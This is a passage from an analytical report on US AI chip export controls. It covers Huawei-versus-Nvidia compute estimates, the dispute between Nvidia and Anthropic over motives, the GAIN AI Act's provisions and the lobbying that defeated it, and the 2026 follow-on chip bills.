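Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal about 880,000 H100s in calculating speed, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to find that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. These figures strongly support Chhabra's claim that compute is China's main weakness.

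Chinese companies can also rent remote access to chips they cannot buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says that this year they have remote access to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in 2026, and that the figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chhabra had asked Congress in December 2025 to end this kind of access, and the BIS rule of November 2026 restricts it.

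Huang's case is stronger when models are compared rather than chips. By July 2026 Chinese open models could increasingly compete with the most advanced products of OpenAI and Anthropic, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The gap of about 25 to one between Nvidia's and Huawei's output has not produced a similar gap in what the models can do. Chhabra says this is because Chinese laboratories make up for their lack of chips partly through distillation. He also asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and electricity.

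That is a fair question, but it makes his position hard to test. Anthropic's April statement has the same weakness. The company took DeepSeek's difficulties as proof that controls work and DeepSeek's progress as a reason to have strong ones, so almost any result would count in favour of controls.

### The disputes over motive

Nvidia attacked Anthropic's honesty as well as its policy. Anthropic's April statement had mentioned smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes) alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). The two companies may have been describing different hardware, since a single processor is much easier to hide than a server. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying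 to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic replied that national security matters more than any one company's interest.

In October Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. He was answering a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about the nature of AI, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* shows, though the remark is sometimes quoted as part of the chip dispute. Anthropic's chief executive brought chips into the exchange. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that the real risk to American leadership was filling China's data centres with American chips, and added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled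 customers.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Its revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the loss would be significant but bearable. The ban also protects the company against distillation.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they slow its Chinese competitors. It also had less to lose than most AI companies from angering Nvidia, since it uses chips from Amazon and Google too. Nvidia's interest in selling to China is at least as clear, given the $50 billion market that Huang described.

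The simplest version of the accusation became harder to defend once Nvidia planned to invest in Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) was already describing Nvidia as a major investor in January 2026, when Amodei publicly attacked the H200 sales from which Nvidia stood to profit. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in Davos, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is exaggerated, because the H200 is a general-purpose chip used mostly for commercial work. Chhabra made a milder comparison in his December testimony. He thought that relaxing the controls could come to look as foolish as the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization.

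### Chhabra's own record

The loophole Anthropic wanted closed had opened while Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the White House, and the Biden administration left office without closing it.

Chhabra does not defend all of that record. When ChinaTalk asked about the slow pace of the controls, he said the person leading technology policy would of course say that the government could have done more, and faster. He attributed the pace to bargaining between industry and national security interests. He was blunter when he spoke for Anthropic in the Senate, saying the company believed that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to keep America's lead.

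His specific criticisms concern chipmaking equipment. He told the senators that the agreements with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies came too late to stop China from stockpiling it. He did not explain in the interview or the testimony why the 2023 limits on chips left out memory.

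## What would the GAIN AI Act have required, and why did it fail?

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It would also have blocked sales to China while American customers had overdue orders for comparable chips. This second condition would probably have mattered more for the H20. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of a defence bill. The House never voted on it, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final law after Nvidia and the White House worked against it.

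### The versions of the bill

GAIN AI stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the act in September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* gives the text of the amendment.

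On 9 October the Senate passed its NDAA, which included a somewhat different version of the act. Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 31 October. Six days later Banks and Warren, with two more senators from each party, introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

The September amendment and both later bills cover the H20, but only because of its memory. They repeat the existing limits on TPP (calculating speed) and performance density, which Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below. They add a test that covers any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has 4,000. The H20 also exceeds a limit of 1,700 on memory and link bandwidth combined, though its links alone (900) are below the separate limit of 1,100. BIS had closed the same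 gap in April with a letter to Nvidia that it could withdraw, whereas the bills would have closed it by law.

| | September amendment | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | All chips above the limits, with no exception for gaming | Data-centre chips | Data-centre chips |
| Licence needed for | Most of the world, except three groups of mostly allied countries | Companies located or headquartered in a country of concern | Same as H.R. 5885 |
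| Seller must certify for | Countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries that host or plan to host their bases | All of those licences | All of those licences |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Seller must publish the price | Yes | Left to BIS | No |
| Definition of a backlog | None | Formal orders not filled within normal delivery times | Same as H.R. 5885 |
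| Exemption for trusted American firms | None | Yes | Yes |

The two later bills define countries of concern as those under an American arms embargo or on the government's list of terrorism-supporting and embargoed states, and they name Hong Kong and Macau separately. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen such countries.

The version that the Senate passed in October also required the seller to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts on Mondaq. Nvidia could hardly have certified that for Alibaba or Tencent, which sell cloud services abroad. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, written shortly before the Senate vote, the measure then covered the H20 through limits such as memory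 bandwidth, and applied to countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The later bills dropped the condition about foreign competition.

In return, they would have let an American company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" send covered chips without the usual licence to its own data centres in any country that was not a country of concern. To qualify, a company would have to guard against theft and diversion, pass annual audits or attest that it complied, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. The exemption would have been valuable to Amazon and Microsoft, which build data centres worldwide.

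### How an application would have worked

Suppose S. 3150 is law and Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company.

1. Nvidia needs a licence, because the H20 is a covered chip and the buyer has its headquarters in China. This is true even if the chips are going to a data centre in Malaysia.
2. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are for sale. It does not have to name the Chinese company or state the price.
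3. American buyers have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips. A start-up asks for 2,000 and a university for 500.
4. Each of them has another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards buying. The start-up signs a contract and the university does nothing, so Nvidia sells 2,000 chips to the start-up and can still apply to export 8,000. If Americans had wanted more than 10,000, Nvidia would have chosen among them, since the bill gives officials no power to do so.
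5. Nvidia certifies that it is not giving foreign buyers a better price or better terms than Americans. It cannot do so if it charges the Chinese company $12,000 a chip and the start-up $13,000. It may charge the Chinese company more, for instance to recover the government's 15%.
6. Nvidia certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for the H20 or for a comparable chip made in a similar way. It also certifies that it cannot reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
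7. If Nvidia does not submit the certification, BIS must deny the licence. If it does, BIS reviews the application as usual and can still refuse.

The right of first refusal (steps 2 to 4) would have delayed the sale by about six weeks at most. It might not have stopped many sales, because American companies can buy much faster chips. But some might have wanted cheap H20s for inference.

Step 6 is far more demanding. Say an American cloud company has a purchase order for 500 Blackwell chips that Nvidia cannot fill within normal delivery times. If a Blackwell chip counts as "comparable" to an H20, that order would block the export of all 8,000 H20s, even if they are already in a warehouse. The bill sets no minimum size for a backlog and does not define "comparable". BIS would have had to write guidance on backlogs, and much of the law's effect would have depended on that guidance.

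The bill would also have required a seller's forecast to take account of what the seller had told investors. Transformer quoted Huang as saying on an earnings call in the summer of 2025, "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Nvidia later distinguished between selling chips and renting them out through the cloud, but under S. 3150 it would have had to explain the remark to BIS.

### Was there a shortage?

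The September amendment opened with a non-binding statement that demand for AI chips far exceeded supply and that chips for China were using up production capacity. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought this was obviously true. He told Transformer that every Nvidia chip TSMC had been able to make since 2022 had many willing buyers. Any chip sold to China therefore came at the expense of a customer elsewhere.

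Nvidia said that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, and that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products". Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, likewise argued that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips, and that high demand for rented chips does not show that Nvidia is unable to supply new ones. If cloud companies are short of electricity or finished buildings, for example, start-ups will struggle to rent chips no matter how few Nvidia sends to China.

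The H20's specifications support Allen's view. Dividing a chip's TPP by its performance density gives its area, which is about 816 square millimetres for both the H20 and the H100. An H20 therefore uses as much silicon as the much faster H100, and it has more memory. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, similarly told Transformer that Nvidia's chips for China and America have the same components and come from the same factories, so in theory Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips instead of H20s.

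Nvidia's claim is most convincing for the H20s it had made before the April restriction, because it could not turn those into anything else. The claim could also be true of some new H20s, if Nvidia made them from chips too defective to sell as H100s, or on production lines that could not make Blackwell chips. It is much harder to believe for new orders as large as those Chinese companies placed in early 2025.

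But Allen's argument does not show that Americans would have received the chips. Nvidia might have sold the chips it withheld from China to buyers in Japan or Saudi Arabia, because the bill did not require it to put Americans ahead of those buyers.

### The objections from industry and think tanks

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, objected within days of the bill's appearance. Its president, Neuffer (2025), told congressional leaders on 5 September that no company would be able to make the required certification. He argued that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by signalling an interest in the chips, and that the normal time to make a chip might count as a backlog. He also said that companies would have to publish confidential prices and customer names. The rules, he added, would extend to chips for gaming consoles and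 to more than 140 additional countries, and would write into law technical limits that were already out of date.

These were reasonable criticisms of the early drafts, and S. 3150 addresses most of them. Buyers have to act within 15 business days, only formal orders that are late by normal commercial standards count as a backlog, and sellers can keep prices and customers secret. The bill leaves out gaming chips and requires new licences only for companies from countries of concern. It does less to fix the technical limits, since BIS could add new ones after three years but has no clear power to relax the old ones. It also does not address the complaint that a single American customer could block a sale, as the example of the 500 Blackwell chips shows.

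Brookings argued that the certification requirement would undermine the global market for American AI chips, and with it American leadership in AI. But in the later bills, the requirement applies only to companies from about two dozen countries, of which China is by far the most important market. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf would not have faced it, and might even have received their chips sooner. The objection is therefore mostly about losing the Chinese market, and its strength depends on whether sales there would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform, as Huang argues. Neuffer went a little further, warning that customers in other countries might start to see American supply as unreliable and turn to foreign competitors.

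CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* disagreed with Allen, who works at the same think tank. It argued that the act would bring back key features of the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, which were meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users. Nvidia made the same comparison. The comparison fits the September amendment, which would have required licences for exports to most of the world. The later bills are closer to the opposite of the rule, because they would have removed licence requirements for trusted American firms in most countries. They still resemble it mainly in requiring those firms to keep at least half of their computing power at home.

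### Who supported the bill

The bill split Republicans. Banks, Moolenaar and Senators Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick supported it, while the president's AI adviser opposed it. Among Democrats, Warren, Chris Coons and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, backed S. 3150. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren presented it as help for small businesses and start-ups that would otherwise have to wait behind China's technology giants.

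The large cloud companies also had a lot to gain, because they buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In early October, Transformer found that none of the leading AI companies had published a formal statement on the bill, although Amodei openly supported export controls. News reports in November listed Anthropic as a backer, which is plausible given what the company had said about the H20, but these reports are weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic would be. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigned for the bill, thought AI companies were afraid that Nvidia would move them "to the back of the line" if they spoke out,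 but he gave no example of Nvidia doing this.

### How the bill was defeated

The Senate's support for the GAIN AI Act was weaker than the 77 to 20 vote on 9 October suggests. That vote was on the whole NDAA, and the act was in a package of amendments considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators never had to vote on the act by itself. In the House, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed adding it to that chamber's NDAA, but their proposal did not reach the floor.

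Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to decide whether to keep a provision that only the Senate had passed, and they could drop it without a public vote. That made private lobbying unusually effective. Sacks had been urging lawmakers to remove the act since before the Senate vote, arguing that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The final agreement in December 2025 left the act out, as MeriTalk reported.

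The administration probably had a reason of its own to oppose the act. None of the versions introduced in Congress let the president waive the certification. In July the government had used the H20 in a trade deal, and in December, as Congress was settling the defence bill, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Under the act, he could not have promised China either chip without first knowing whether Nvidia had overdue US orders.

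### The bills that followed in 2026

In 2026 Banks and Warren led a Senate campaign for three other bills, which restrict exports directly instead of giving Americans priority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in the House and Banks took up in the Senate, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to countries of concern. Senators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news report republished in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for less powerful advanced chips. The bill also includes a provision from McCormick aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres.

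The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, chiefly those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their export controls into line. An earlier draft banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but after negotiations the bill would let them do so with American permission.

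By July the three bills were due to go into the Senate's next NDAA. They faced significant opposition in the technology industry, according to the report on Banks's site. In September Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for large technology companies. This distanced it further from an industry that was largely resisting controls Anthropic had long asked for.

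The sponsors are in a much stronger political position in December 2026 than they were a year earlier. House and Senate leaders have agreed to put the three bills into the final NDAA, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, says this was the first time he had signalled support. Congress has not yet passed the package.

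At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks asked how he could now say he supported the legislation after Nvidia had lobbied hard against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia has less to lose this time, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The 18-month ban would not apply to the H20, which is far less powerful than a Blackwell chip.
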